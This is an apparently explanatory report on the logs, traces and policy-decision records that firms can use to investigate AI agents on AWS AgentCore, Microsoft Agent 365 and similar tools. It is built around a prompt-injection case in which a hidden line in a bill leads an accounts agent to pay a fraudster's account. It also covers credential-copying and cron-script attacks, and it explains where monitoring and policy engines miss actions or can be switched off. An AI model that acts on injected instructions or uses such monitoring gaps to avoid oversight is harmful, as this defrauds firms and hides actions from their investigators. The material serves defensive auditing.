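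Each detector's score is the probability that it rates a random attack session as more suspicious than a random harmless one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For attacks that copied credentials into a log, the average score was 0.59 with application records and 0.98 with kernel records, because the copying never appeared in the transcript. For attacks that planted misleading references in material the agent retrieved, the score was 0.91 with application records and 0.70 with kernel records. With both kinds of records combined, the average was at least 0.83 for every kind of attack.

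The misdirected payment is probably more like the planted references. Only a line of text in a bill was wrong, and the system calls would look much like those of any other payment. A firm that monitored only the kernel would have little chance of noticing the error.

These scores may somewhat overstate how well kernel records work. For some attacks, King and colleagues counted a session as malicious only if the expected system calls appeared, which favors detectors that read system calls. A firm's existing server monitoring may also not be enough. Falco, a common open-source monitor, scored only about 0.57 with its default rules.

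### The target service

The service that carries out an action usually has the best evidence that the action happened. For example, a payment system records the amount and the account even if it never receives the bill. An agent can't change this record unless its credentials also let it edit the service's logs.

However, a service may not record every operation. According to AWS's *Logging data events*, CloudTrail, the audit log of Amazon Web Services (AWS), does not log operations on the data inside a resource by default, and customers pay extra for these entries. An agent could therefore read a firm's stored files without leaving an entry in CloudTrail. Coverage can be better for services made for agents. For example, AWS logs all actions by authenticated tools of its own MCP server in CloudTrail.

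A service may also be unable to tell an agent from a person. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agent products as of 31 December 2025. Only seven published a stable name and a range of network addresses that websites could use to recognise them. Six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its web requests so that a website could verify where they came from. A supplier's website might therefore record an agent's order as an ordinary customer's.

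### Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's agent platform, has separate services for running agents, storing their memory, connecting them to tools through a gateway, and supplying built-in tools such as a browser. All of these services produce metrics by default, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore generated observability data* (May 2026), and send them to CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service. AgentCore's rule engine produces spans as well.

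Spans from the agent itself need more setup. AWS's *Add observability to your Amazon Bedrock AgentCore resources* (June 2026) tells customers to turn on CloudWatch Transaction Search once and to add AWS's version of the OpenTelemetry library to the agent's code. They must turn on tracing for memory separately. AgentCore creates a log for each agent automatically, but customers must choose a destination for memory and gateway logs, and the built-in tools have no logs unless developers write their own.

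Suppose the firm runs its accounts agent on AgentCore with only these basic defaults. The morning after the misdirected payment, it has metrics showing that the agent ran and the gateway handled some calls, plus whatever the agent's code wrote to its log. It has no spans, so it has no copy of the bill or its hidden line unless a developer had chosen to log the text.

CloudTrail doesn't fill the gap. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway event types* distinguishes changes to a gateway from calls through it. CloudTrail keeps records of changes for 90 days by default, so the firm can find out who created or altered the gateway. It records calls only if the customer has enabled and paid for this logging. Enabling it now would record only future calls, so it wouldn't help the firm investigate this fraud.

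Even with this setting on, CloudTrail might not show where the money went. AWS's *Understanding Gateway CloudTrail Events*, which dates from AgentCore's preview release, says that these entries hide the contents of requests and responses. If that is still true, an investigator could see that the agent called the gateway, but not that it sent $4,200 to the account ending 7302. Refused calls are also easy to overlook, because AWS puts gateway errors inside the response field and a search of CloudTrail's usual error field would miss them.

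Deployment tools can change which records a customer gets by default. In *I tried out the new feature where Amazon Bedrock AgentCore trace spans*, Jinno (2026) deployed a new agent in July 2026 with AgentCore's command-line tool. The tool's template already included the tracing library, and deployment turned on Transaction Search. One question, "What is 125 plus 417?", produced 10 spans, 22 structured log entries and 13 lines of ordinary output. The spans contained the user's question and the details of the tool call, although OpenTelemetry recommends leaving such text out by default. They also used the field `gen_ai.system`, which OpenTelemetry had already replaced.

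Jinno then made the addition tool reject numbers above 1,000 and asked for 2,000 plus 500. Jinno copied the trace identifier from the error in the log and used it to find the user's question, the arguments the model chose and the tool's rejection. The spans matched the reply, in which the agent told the user that the tool couldn't handle numbers above 1,000 and then gave the answer, 2,500, anyway. An investigator could trace the accounts agent's payment the same way if its spans exist and contain the text.

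Another agent on the same platform may have no spans if its developers deployed it some other way. Each agent created since 20 July 2026 sends its spans to its own log group, a CloudWatch store that the firm can protect separately. Older agents send theirs to a store shared across the account unless someone changes a setting.

Anyone who controls an agent's settings can remove AgentCore's default tracing configuration with an environment variable, which AWS provides for firms that send their telemetry to another product. A firm that depends on the default tracing spans should restrict who can change this variable and monitor changes to it.

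### Microsoft Agent 365, Purview and Defender

Agent 365 is Microsoft's service for managing a firm's agents. It covers agents from Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Foundry and agents that run on other companies' platforms. Its default record is closer to an audit log than to a set of metrics. As of June 2026, creating an agent instance in Agent 365 automatically turns on auditing in Purview, Microsoft's compliance product. The audit covers agents' exchanges with people, tools and other agents.

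Microsoft says the audit log captures prompts and responses, along with references to any Microsoft 365 files the agent used. But in its description of eDiscovery, the Purview tool for legal searches, Microsoft says the prompts and responses are in the user's mailbox. An investigator may therefore need permission to search both places to get the full text.

Purview's retention policies and eDiscovery cover less than its audit does. They apply to exchanges between agents and people, but Microsoft doesn't list tool calls among the interactions they support. In the payment case, they would cover the user's request and the agent's reply, but only the audit would cover the call that sent the money. An investigator needs that call most, so the firm should check how long the audit log keeps it and whether the entry includes the account number.

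Agents built in Copilot Studio report to Agent 365 automatically, but as of May 2026 Microsoft requires developers of custom agents to add observability themselves. Developers may forget to add it for a tool, so a custom agent's presence in Agent 365 is weak evidence that its records are complete.

Agent 365 also connects to Microsoft Defender, which looks for unusual or risky behaviour. Purview's Insider Risk Management can send Defender signs of prompt injection, but only for agents that the customer has explicitly included in a policy, so an agent's activity can be audited automatically without anyone receiving an alert.

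### Platform defaults compared

The table gives the defaults for the two platforms, with the date of the documentation or test. S3 is AWS's file storage and Firehose is its service for streaming data to other systems.

| Service and date | Recorded by default | Needs switching on | Prompts and outputs | Retention | Export to a SIEM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentCore agents (June–July 2026) | Metrics and a log for each agent | Spans, unless the deployment tool does it | In the spans in Jinno's test | Logs remain after the agent's deletion | Through CloudWatch, S3 or Firehose |
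| AgentCore memory and gateway (May–June 2026) | Metrics | Logs and spans | Not in the default metrics | Depends on the chosen destination | Through CloudWatch, S3 or Firehose |
| AgentCore built-in tools (May–June 2026) | Metrics | Tracing, and logs that developers write | Only if developers record them | Depends on the chosen destination | Through CloudWatch, S3 or Firehose |
| CloudTrail records of the gateway (undated; redaction from preview release) | Changes to the gateway | Calls through the gateway, at extra cost | Redacted | 90 days for changes; longer if the customer sets up a trail | Through S3, once the customer sets up a trail |
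| Agent 365 with Purview (May–June 2026) | Audit events for each agent instance | Telemetry from custom agents; most other Purview policies | Yes | Customer's policies for exchanges with people | Risk signals go to Defender |

The 90 days may be too short for a fraud discovered at the end of the financial year, and the law may require firms to keep some records longer.

Sending AgentCore records to a SIEM usually takes extra setup. Elastic's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, for example, requires customers to install a collector that fetches metrics from CloudWatch. Sumo Logic's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* offers ready-made dashboards for the platform's logs and metrics. Neither can show spans that the firm did not record.

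### LangSmith, Langfuse and Arize Phoenix

A firm with agents on several platforms may prefer to trace them all with one tool, such as LangSmith, Langfuse or Arize Phoenix. Wong and Chen compared the three tools' documentation in September 2026. LangSmith organises each trace as a set of "runs" and accepts OpenTelemetry data. Langfuse records model calls, tool calls and other steps, and can draw them as a graph. Phoenix uses OpenTelemetry and a related set of conventions, OpenInference, to trace model calls, tools and document searches.

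Tracing tools such as LangSmith and Langfuse have no platform-wide default because they record only what a developer has connected to them. They make records from different platforms easier to search together, but the records still come from the agent's own code. Bao and colleagues point out that in the cron attack, LangSmith or Langfuse could record the request that started it and perhaps the call that wrote the script. Neither would record cron running the script or the connection to the attacker. Adding a second tracing tool to the same code would leave the same gap.

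### Agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

The records a firm can itself collect about a ready-made agent depend largely on where the agent runs. Claude Code runs in a terminal, usually on the user's computer, so a firm can monitor it through the operating system. ChatGPT Agent runs on a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts. A firm can't install a kernel monitor there, so it has to rely on records from OpenAI and from the services the agent used.

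In Google's Gemini Enterprise, an event such as an incoming email can start an agent without any person involved. Nobody may be watching such a run, so a saved record matters more than a live display. The harnesses of Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex are open source, so a firm can read the code to check what they record.

The 2025 AI Agent Index shows how much the 30 products differed in what they let people see:

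- Ten provided detailed traces of the agent's actions, with visible reasoning.
- Six showed summarised reasoning without detailed traces of tool use.
- Twelve had no usage monitoring, or only told users when they reached a usage limit.

For many of the business agents, Staufer and colleagues could not tell from public information whether customers could monitor individual runs. They relied on public documents and developers' replies and didn't test the products, so some products may record more than these figures suggest. The counts also concern what a product displays, and a user may be able to watch every action on screen while the firm's security team has no copy to search later.

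### Agent inventories and unregistered agents

An agent inventory is a list of the agents a firm uses, ideally with an owner for each. Purview's overview lists agents active in the last 30 days, ordered by risk. It can show each agent's owner, creation date and user ID, and the agent it is an instance of. An agent that pays suppliers once a quarter could be missing from the overview during an investigation, although its older audit entries may still exist.

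A platform records a run when its own software runs the agent, when a tracing library sends it data, or when a call passes through its gateway. An unregistered agent leaves no record because none of these happens. For example, if an accounts employee wrote a script on a laptop that sent bills to a model and paid them with the department's password, Agent 365 would have no entry for it and AgentCore would have no metrics.

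The payment would still appear in the payment system's log, but under the department's name. A kernel monitor on the laptop could record the script and its network connections, and the model provider may have a record of the requests. The firm could look for such agents before an incident by listing every program and credential that uses the payment system and comparing the list with the inventory. This works best if each registered agent has its own credentials rather than a shared password.

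## How policy decision logs work

A policy decision log records each time a rule engine allowed or refused an action, and which rule determined the result. A complete trace of the $4,200 payment would show that the agent called `send_payment` and that the call succeeded, but not which of the firm's rules allowed the call or whether anything had checked it.

A policy engine is a program that compares a request with written rules and returns an answer. For agents it usually works alongside a gateway, since tool calls already pass through there. A single call goes through these steps:

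1. The gateway receives the call and identifies the caller, the action (here, the tool), the resource it acts on, and the arguments.
2. The policy engine evaluates its rules against this information.
3. The engine returns "allow" or "deny".
4. The gateway passes the call to the tool or returns an error to the agent.
5. The engine or the gateway writes the decision to a log.

The model proposes the call but has no part in enforcing the rules (InfoQ, 2026). So a hidden instruction in a bill can change which calls the agent proposes, but not how the engine applies the rules to them.

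### What a decision record needs

The log format of Open Policy Agent (OPA), an open-source policy engine, is a good general model. OPA's *Decision Logs* describes about twenty fields. The table matches the most useful ones to what an investigator would want to know about the payment. Its values are invented.

| Content | For the $4,200 payment | OPA field |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identifier of the decision | A unique code | `decision_id` |
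| Time | 09:14:07.95 | `timestamp` |
| Link to the trace | `7d3e…` and `3b6f…` | `trace_id`, `span_id` |
| Caller | The accounts agent, for a named user | `input`, if the gateway supplies it |
| Action, resource and arguments | `send_payment`, the payment service, $4,200, account ending 7302 | `input` |
| Rule that decided | `pay-up-to-5000` | `ids`, if the rule has one |
| Version of the rules | Revision 41 | `revision`, under `bundles` |
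| Answers from outside sources | None | `nd_builtin_cache` |
| Decision | Allow | `result` |
| Whether the gateway enforced it | Yes | None |

The version of the rules is easy to overlook. If the firm lowers its limit from $5,000 to $4,000 after the fraud, an investigator who reads the new rules a month later would wrongly conclude that the payment broke the rules and the engine failed to enforce them. OPA loads its rules in bundles and records the revision of each bundle it used. This helps only if the firm also keeps the old bundles, because a revision number doesn't contain the rules themselves.

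OPA's `requested_by` field identifies the software that queried OPA, for example by its network address. If every query comes from the gateway, the field will be the same for every agent. For the log to show which agent and user were behind a request, the gateway has to include them in the input.

Some rules also depend on data outside the request. A rule might fetch a list of blocked accounts from another server, and if the list later changes, even the right version of the rules may not reproduce the original decision. OPA can save the responses it received so that an investigator can replay the decision. StrongDM's *Policy Evaluation and Authorization Information in Logs* describes access-control logs that similarly include the entities and context the engine used.

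OPA records the answer it returned to the gateway. A faulty gateway could receive "deny" and run the tool anyway, so an investigator needs a separate record of whether the tool ran.

### How a decision log loses entries

Decision logging in Open Policy Agent (OPA) is optional, and several of its settings remove information. Drop rules discard whole entries to save space. One of OPA's examples discards every "allow" decision from a particular set of policy rules. That may be reasonable for a busy messaging system where only refusals matter. On the accounts agent's gateway, the same drop rule would discard the record of the misdirected payment, because the policy allowed that payment.

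Masking removes or replaces sensitive fields, such as passwords, before OPA sends the entry. OPA lists the affected fields in `erased` or `masked`, so a reader can tell that a password was removed or replaced. The list matters because a masking rule can also add a value that was not in the original request.

If a log server fails to accept an upload, OPA queues the entries and tries again. But if the firm sets a maximum number of log entries per second, OPA drops any above it. OPA is most likely to reach this limit during a burst of activity, which an attack may well cause. A firm can check for gaps by comparing the number of allowed payments in the decision log with the number in the payment system's own log.

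### AgentCore Policy and its rules

The rule engine in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is a more specific case. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), it left preview on 3 March 2026. It evaluates calls at the AgentCore gateway, outside the agent's code, against rules in Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed. A Cedar rule for the firm's limit might look like this, with a shortened gateway name:

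```
permit (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Payments___send_payment",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"accounts-gateway"
) when { context.input.amount <= 5000 };
```

`principal` is the caller, and the rule puts no condition on it, so any caller qualifies. A rule that starts with `forbid` instead of `permit` is a prohibition. AgentCore allows a call only if at least one permission applies and no prohibition does. An engine with no rules therefore refuses every call, as AWS's *Policy authoring guide* notes.

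Suppose the firm also forbids payments to accounts on a fraud list, and the account ending 7302 isn't on it. The $4,200 payment matches the permission and no prohibition, so AgentCore allows it. A $6,000 payment matches neither rule, so AgentCore refuses it by default. A $300 payment to a listed account matches both, and AgentCore refuses it because prohibitions override permissions. The two refusals should look different in the log, because only the record of the $300 payment can include a deciding rule.

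Teams can describe rules in English and have AgentCore convert them to Cedar, but an investigator needs the Cedar text because the two versions can differ. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* contains an apparently accidental example. The English description lets a user called John process refunds of "$500 or less", but the Cedar condition is `context.input.amount < 500`, so AgentCore would refuse a refund of exactly $500. An investigator with only the English version would think that AgentCore had made a mistake.

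### Enforcing and log-only modes

New rules can block legitimate work, so AgentCore lets a firm try them on live traffic first. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes two settings, one for the whole engine and one for each rule.

| | Rule in `ACTIVE` mode | Rule in `LOG_ONLY` mode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engine in `ENFORCE` mode | AgentCore applies the rule to the call | AgentCore records the result, but the rule has no effect |
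| Engine in `LOG_ONLY` mode | AgentCore records the result and blocks nothing | AgentCore records the result and blocks nothing |

The engine's setting takes precedence, so an active prohibition blocks nothing if someone has left the engine in log-only mode. The names are also easy to misread. In AWS's sample list of rules, one rule has the enforcement mode `LOG_ONLY` and the status `ACTIVE`. An investigator who checked only the status would think the rule had been blocking calls.

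AgentCore publishes three counts for log-only rules. `LogOnlyMatches` counts the requests on which a rule fired. `LogOnlyDecisionFlips` counts those on which the rule would have changed the decision. `LogOnlyEvalIncomplete` shows that AgentCore finished only part of the log-only evaluation for a request.

For example, the firm might test a log-only rule that prohibits payments above $3,000. Suppose the rule matches 60 payments in a week, but AgentCore had already refused 10 of them because they were above $5,000. Enforcing the rule would change the other 50 decisions, and staff can review those payments to see how much legitimate work it would interrupt.

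AgentCore tests each log-only rule against the active rules, but not against other log-only rules. If one log-only rule forbids weekend payments and eight of those payments also violate another log-only rule, each rule's count includes those eight. Adding the counts would overstate the effect of turning on both rules.

AWS treats a steady zero for changed decisions as a sign that a rule won't block current traffic. The zero also suggests that the rule wouldn't have stopped anything during the test, so it isn't evidence that the rule can catch an attack. A zero is even weaker evidence if many evaluations were incomplete, since some matches may be missing.

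For each request, AgentCore also lists the log-only rules that matched and those that would have changed the decision. It caps each list at 1,000 entries, and AWS advises firms with very large numbers of log-only rules to use the metrics for totals. Few firms will have 1,000 log-only rules that match one request, so a missing entry is more likely to be due to an incomplete evaluation.

### Choosing a guardrail threshold

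Whether text contains a prompt injection is a matter of degree, unlike whether an amount exceeds a $5,000 limit. A guardrail is a filter that scores text for such problems. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) announced in June that AgentCore rules could use these scores for both tool inputs and outputs. If the accounts agent opens bills through the gateway, a guardrail could check the bill with the hidden line before the agent reads it.

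The firm has to choose the score above which the rule refuses a request. Two measures that help are precision, the share of flagged requests that are malicious, and recall, the share of malicious requests that the rule flags. Suppose a firm runs a guardrail in log-only mode on 1,000 requests, and staff later find that 20 were malicious.

| Threshold | Malicious requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Precision | Recall |
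| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 12 of 20 | 3 of 980 | 12/15 = 80% | 12/20 = 60% |
| 0.5 | 18 of 20 | 40 of 980 | 18/58 = 31% | 18/20 = 90% |

The lower threshold catches six more attacks and flags 37 more harmless requests. If a clerk needs ten minutes to clear each false alarm, the extra alarms add about six hours of work. Six payments of $4,200 come to $25,200, so for payments the lower threshold looks better despite its poor precision. For a tool that only looks up suppliers' opening hours, the higher threshold would probably be enough.

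Precision also depends on how common attacks are. If only 2 in 1,000 requests were malicious and the guardrail worked equally well, precision would fall to about 4% at the lower threshold and 28% at the higher one. A firm that tests with a high share of attacks will therefore overestimate its precision in normal use. Recall is also uncertain because, with only 20 malicious requests, each one changes it by five percentage points.

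AWS recommends collecting scores for days or weeks. A firm without labelled examples can have staff classify samples from the high, middle and low score ranges. Checking the low range is tedious, but a firm that reviews only flagged requests can't estimate recall, because it never sees the attacks the guardrail missed.

AWS's instructions are unclear about which scores a firm will get. In the workflow, AWS says AgentCore publishes a score for every request, but in the table of metrics it describes this as the score for a rule that matched. If the table is right, a test that starts at AWS's suggested threshold of 0.7 would miss all the lower scores. Starting near zero avoids the problem whichever description is right, and a log-only rule won't block any requests even at that threshold.

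### Whether AgentCore logs every decision

AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* promises consistent rules for all agents, "with every enforcement decision logged through CloudWatch metrics and logs". In *Confirm policy determination results in LOG_ONLY mode of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy*, Kanno (2025) looked for those decisions in the preview version a few days after its release.

Kanno put the engine in log-only mode on a gateway with a $1,000 refund limit, then requested refunds of $500 and $2,000. Both went through, as they should in that mode. In the gateway's ordinary logs, the entries for the two refunds differed only in amount, and nothing showed that the second had broken the rules.

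The decision appeared only after Kanno turned on tracing for the gateway and repeated the test. The trace then had a span for the policy check, which recorded the decision `DENY`, the mode `LOG_ONLY`, and the reason that no rule had permitted the call. Someone who saw `DENY` without the mode would wrongly conclude that the refund never happened. The span's status was `OK` because the check had run without error, so a search for failed spans would miss the denial.

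When Kanno's gateway was enforcing its rules, a refusal appeared in the ordinary log as an error with a reason. The entry didn't include the tool's name or the amount, so an investigator would have to look for them in other records with the same request identifier.

Kanno's test shows that a firm could read AWS's promise, turn on the gateway's logs, and still be unable to see what its rules had decided. This doesn't quite contradict AWS, because a log-only result is arguably not an "enforcement decision" and the preview may have behaved differently from the current version.

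AWS's current documentation mostly agrees with Kanno's findings. It lists metrics and spans, but not logs, as the data that Policy provides. Policy provides the metrics by default. *AgentCore Gateway + Policy の料金を整理する* (山本, 2026), a Japanese guide to AgentCore's costs, describes counts of allowed and refused requests for each tool, and a separate count of requests refused because no rule applied. From these counts, the accounts department could learn that AgentCore allowed 37 payments that day, but not which rule allowed the one to the account ending 7302.

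To see individual decisions, the firm has to enable tracing on the gateway and complete the one-time setup for viewing spans. CloudWatch can keep those spans in a log group, so AWS's promise may be true in the sense that the decisions end up in a kind of log. An investigator would still want the ordinary gateway logs, because the span in Kanno's test didn't contain the amount. The two records share a trace identifier, so the investigator can match them.

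Kanno's span also had no field for the version of the rules. A rule's identifier doesn't show the version, since a team can change a rule's text and keep the identifier. In CloudTrail, 山本 found 97 attempts to update rules on one day of testing in March 2026, 67 of them successful. A live system should have far fewer changes, but a rule's identifier and a date may still not be enough to establish which text applied. CloudTrail records these updates by default, so an investigator can compare their times with the time of the decision. The comparison leaves some doubt about calls made just after an update, because AWS says that changes take a few seconds to apply. Firms should keep their own dated copy of every version of their rules.

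### Running totals across several calls

Cedar evaluates one request at a time. InfoQ explains that the same request always gets the same answer, whatever happened before, which makes decisions easy to audit. It also means that a $5,000 limit doesn't prevent three payments of $4,200 to the same account.

AWS's newer rule language, Dogwood, adds conditions about earlier calls in the same session. The firm could use it to limit the total paid in a session to $10,000. AWS's *Temporal policies* explains that such a rule counts the current request, so the engine would allow two payments of $4,200 and refuse the third, which would bring the total to $12,600.

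The calling software supplies the session identifier, and each new session starts with an empty history, so an agent that could start new sessions could keep paying. AgentCore's gateway can also limit calls by user and tool, according to AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, but these limits count requests rather than dollars, and they let calls through if the limiter has a temporary fault.

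These rules make decisions harder to reconstruct, because an investigator who wants to know why AgentCore refused the third payment needs the record of the first two. AgentCore's spans show whether the engine evaluated any rules about earlier calls, but AWS warns that this doesn't mean such a rule matched or determined the decision. If a team adds or changes one of these rules, AgentCore ends the affected sessions, so it never applies a mixture of old and new rules to a session's history.

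### Records of human approval

Dogwood can also require a person's approval before an action. In AWS's example, an agent may sell shares only if an approval tool returned "approved" within the past hour for the same stock and number of shares. A similar rule for payments should match the account number as well as the supplier and the amount.

The engine in this example checks what the approval tool returned, so it can't detect whether a person read the request or whether the tool returned "approved" because of a fault. The approval tool therefore needs its own record of the approver's identity, the time, the answer, and the exact details on the approver's screen. It should also record refusals and unanswered requests, since an agent that asks five times before someone agrees is worth investigating.

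The wording of a confirmation question affects how much the user's approval proves. Since May 2026, a tool behind AgentCore's gateway has been able to pause and ask the user for confirmation. The example in AWS's release notes is "Confirm you want to proceed with this refund?" It doesn't state the amount or the recipient, so a saved "yes" would be poor evidence that the user agreed to a particular refund.

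Approvals also expire, because Dogwood's conditions can look back 24 hours at most. A manager's approval on Friday afternoon can't authorise a payment on Monday. For slower approvals, a firm could use AWS Step Functions, a service for running multi-step processes, which AgentCore's gateway has supported since October 2026. Step Functions' long-running workflows can wait for a person's response, and they record each step in their own history, which the agent's code doesn't write.

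### Calls that bypass the rules, and wrong calls that pass them

AWS says AgentCore applies its rules only to calls that go through the gateway. A payment that the agent makes directly from a shell therefore produces no policy decision. In June 2026, AWS partly fixed this by letting firms configure agents hosted on AgentCore to accept calls only from the gateway. A payment service that runs elsewhere needs its own restriction on direct calls.

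A lack of refusals in the decision log can also mislead. When an agent requests the list of available tools, AgentCore leaves out those that the caller could never use under the rules, according to AWS documentation quoted by 山本. An agent that doesn't see `send_payment` in the list may never try to call it, even if a hidden instruction tells it to pay someone. The log would then contain no refused payment for the security team to notice.

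The misdirected payment has the opposite problem. The engine applied the rule correctly and allowed the payment, but the rule was too weak because it limited the amount without checking the recipient.

The firm could write a better rule in Dogwood that permits a payment only if a supplier lookup earlier in the session returned the same account number. The lookup would return the account ending 1180, so AgentCore would refuse the payment to 7302, and the refusal would be in the trace the next morning. The rule works only if the supplier file is correct. If the fraudster had first persuaded a clerk to change the account on file, the lookup would return 7302 and AgentCore would allow the payment.

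## How actions are tied to the authority behind them

A trace can show which steps led to the $4,200 payment, and a policy decision log can show which rule allowed it. An investigator also needs to know which delegation the agent was using, meaning the authority a person or service gave it for the task. The investigator can then tell who is answerable for the payment and look for other harm the agent did with the same authority.

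### Authority and causation

A delegation and a trace often cover different sets of actions. For example, a user might ask the agent on Monday to pay the week's bills. The agent starts a new run each time a bill arrives, so by Friday one delegation may cover a dozen traces, although no run caused another.

One trace can also contain several delegations. On Wednesday the agent receives a $9,000 bill, which is over its $5,000 limit. It asks a manager, who authorises that one payment, and the agent pays the bill in the same run. The agent read the bill on the user's authority but paid it on the manager's. An investigator who assumed the user had authorised everything in the trace would hold the wrong person responsible for the payment.

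### Why logs and traces can't identify the delegation

*Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) proves that ordinary logs and traces cannot, in general, show which delegation an action belonged to. In the paper's example, one agent works under two delegations, d₁ and d₂, at the same time. It produces two traces, A and B, and uses Drive for files, Slack for messages and Confluence for shared pages. The last column of the table is an addition to the paper's example.

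| Event | Action | Trace | Split by trace | Split by tool | Another split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| e₁ | Drive: read r₁ | A | d₁ | d₁ | d₁ |
| e₂ | Slack: read r₂ | B | d₂ | d₂ | d₁ |
| e₃ | Drive: read r₃ | A | d₁ | d₁ | d₂ |
| e₄ | Confluence: read r₄ | B | d₂ | d₂ | d₂ |
| e₅ | Slack: post r₅ | B | d₂ | d₂ | d₁ |
| e₆ | Drive: write r₆ | A | d₁ | d₁ | d₂ |

The first split puts every action in trace A under d₁, and the second puts every action in Drive under d₁. These are the same assignment, because the agent used Drive only in trace A and did nothing else in that trace. Mishra and Sharad, however, present them as two different assignments that fit the same log.

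The split in the last column fixes the example. The first delegation reads a file and a Slack channel and then posts a message, while the second reads a file and a Confluence page and then writes to Drive. The log is consistent with this split. If r₁ is a salary file, the difference matters because only in the last column does the same delegation read it and post to Slack.

The proof doesn't depend on the example. Let E be the recorded events, R_causal the links between them, and attr the details of each event, such as its time and tool. D is the set of delegations, and R_auth lists which events belong to which delegation. Ordinary recording works like a function F that discards the last two:

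F(E, R_causal, attr, D, R_auth) = (E, R_causal, attr)

If R_auth and R′_auth are two different ways to divide the same two or more events between d₁ and d₂, F gives the same output for both, so nobody can recover the correct division from the output. Six events can be divided in 2⁶ − 2 = 62 ways that give each delegation at least one event.

This ambiguity comes mostly from the assumption that the log leaves out the delegation. Real logs often contain other clues. An investigator could rule out many of the 62 divisions if the two delegations came from different users and the log names the user, or if one delegation didn't permit the use of Slack. Recorded prompts would also help.

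The result matters most when one user gives one agent two overlapping tasks with the same permissions, which a busy user might do every day. A second example from Mishra and Sharad covers this case and works as intended. One user's agent performs five actions within a short time, each with its own trace. Grouping the actions by time gives one task, grouping by tool gives two, and grouping by trace gives five.

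### Recording the delegation at a gateway

Mishra and Sharad propose recording the delegation at the moment the agent acts. Their format is called the common information model (CIM), and it depends on a gateway that does four things:

- It issues an identifier for each delegation and ties it to the authenticated person or service behind it.
- It attaches the identifier to every tool call. If a sub-agent receives part of the task under a new delegation, the gateway links the new identifier to the parent delegation.
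- It translates each tool's operations into a few common actions, at minimum read, write, share and invoke. Creating a Google document becomes `write`, and posting to Slack becomes `share`.
- It records the delegation as "unknown" when a call arrives without one, so a reader can tell such a call from one whose record went missing.

The gateway has to issue or check the identifiers itself. If it accepted whatever the agent sent, a compromised agent could attribute its actions to someone else's delegation.

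The CIM leaves out prompts and the contents of tool calls. For the misdirected payment, it would show that the accounts agent used the payment service under the user's delegation, but the required fields include neither the amount nor the account. It also does not assess intent, so it would record the payment under the user's delegation even though a fraudster's hidden line caused it.

### Finding everything touched under one delegation

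With these identifiers, an investigator can list every resource the agent used under one delegation. Mishra and Sharad call this the delegation's blast radius. The accounts agent's week might produce these records:

| Trace | Agent | Action | Resource | Delegation | Parent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monday, 1 | Accounts | read | $4,200 bill | `del-1` | none |
| Monday, 1 | Accounts | invoke | Payment service | `del-1` | none |
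| Monday, 2 | Supplier checker | read | Supplier file | `del-2` | `del-1` |
| Wednesday, 3 | Accounts | read | $9,000 bill | `del-1` | none |
| Wednesday, 3 | Accounts | invoke | Payment service | `del-3` | none |
| Wednesday, 4 | Accounts | read | Payroll file | unknown | unknown |

The investigator selects `del-1` and its descendants, then lists the distinct resources. For a delegation d, the result is the set of resource(e) for every pair (d′, e) in R_auth where d′ is d or one of its descendants. For `del-1`, this gives the two bills, the payment service and the supplier file. The supplier file is included through the parent link, even though the supplier checker, a sub-agent, had its own trace.

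The payroll file isn't on the list, but the list has an "unknown" entry, so the investigator knows it may be incomplete. The $9,000 payment is also missing, because the manager authorised it separately under `del-3`. The investigator still needs the trace to discover that this payment followed from a bill the agent read under `del-1`.

### Detecting actions that widen without approval

The same records can show an agent starting to do new kinds of things under an old delegation. Mishra and Sharad summarise a delegation as a set of combinations of tool type, action, resource type and sensitivity level. They call it drift when this set grows without a new approval.

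In their example, a user asks an agent to summarise fourth-quarter sales. The agent reads the sales spreadsheet and searches the customer database, which both plausibly fit the task. It then reads a table of employees' pay and shares a detailed breakdown in a large Slack channel. The last two steps each add a new combination. A detector would compare them with the agent's early actions and flag the delegation if it found a serious addition and no approval.

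The detector is a sketch, and the experiments don't measure its false alarms. It builds its baseline from an agent's early actions, so if the agent read the pay table early on, the detector would treat that as normal. As written, it also accepts an approval that comes after the new action, so an investigator should check which came first. It would probably miss the misdirected payment, because the accounts agent pays bills every day and only the account number was new.

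### How well other methods recover delegations

Mishra and Sharad compared the CIM with three ways of grouping events that lack delegation identifiers:

- **B0** groups events by trace. If an event has no trace identifier, B0 uses a session or task identifier, or leaves the event on its own.
- **B1** groups events that happen close together, within 5 seconds, 30 seconds or 2 minutes, whichever works best.
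- **B2** combines trace and session groups with time windows and with matches on the user, agent and tool. It is meant to approximate what security teams do now in a SIEM, the system in which they collect and search logs.

Most of the data came from a simulation with 10,000 users and 100,000 agents, which ran each of three workflows 3,000 times. In W1, an agent reads from several tools in parallel and then combines the results. In W2, it passes work to sub-agents, and in W3, it retries and backtracks. Only 60% to 80% of the simulated events had trace identifiers.

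Ambiguity is the number of different groupings that fit the records, so 1 is best. Recall is the share of a delegation's actions that a method finds. The table gives medians, with the 5th percentile of recall in brackets. The last column gives the number of causally unconnected parts in a typical delegation.

| Workflow | Ambiguity: B0 | B1 | B2 | Recall: B0 | B1 | B2 | Unconnected parts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
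| W1, parallel reads | 1 | 169 | 1,543 | 0.06 (0.03) | 1 (0.79) | 1 (1) | 35 |
| W2, sub-agents | 1 | 10,856 | 107,718 | 1 (0.50) | 1 (1) | 1 (1) | 1 |
| W3, retries | 1 | 130 | 1,107 | 0.04 (0.03) | 1 (0.68) | 1 (1) | 55 |

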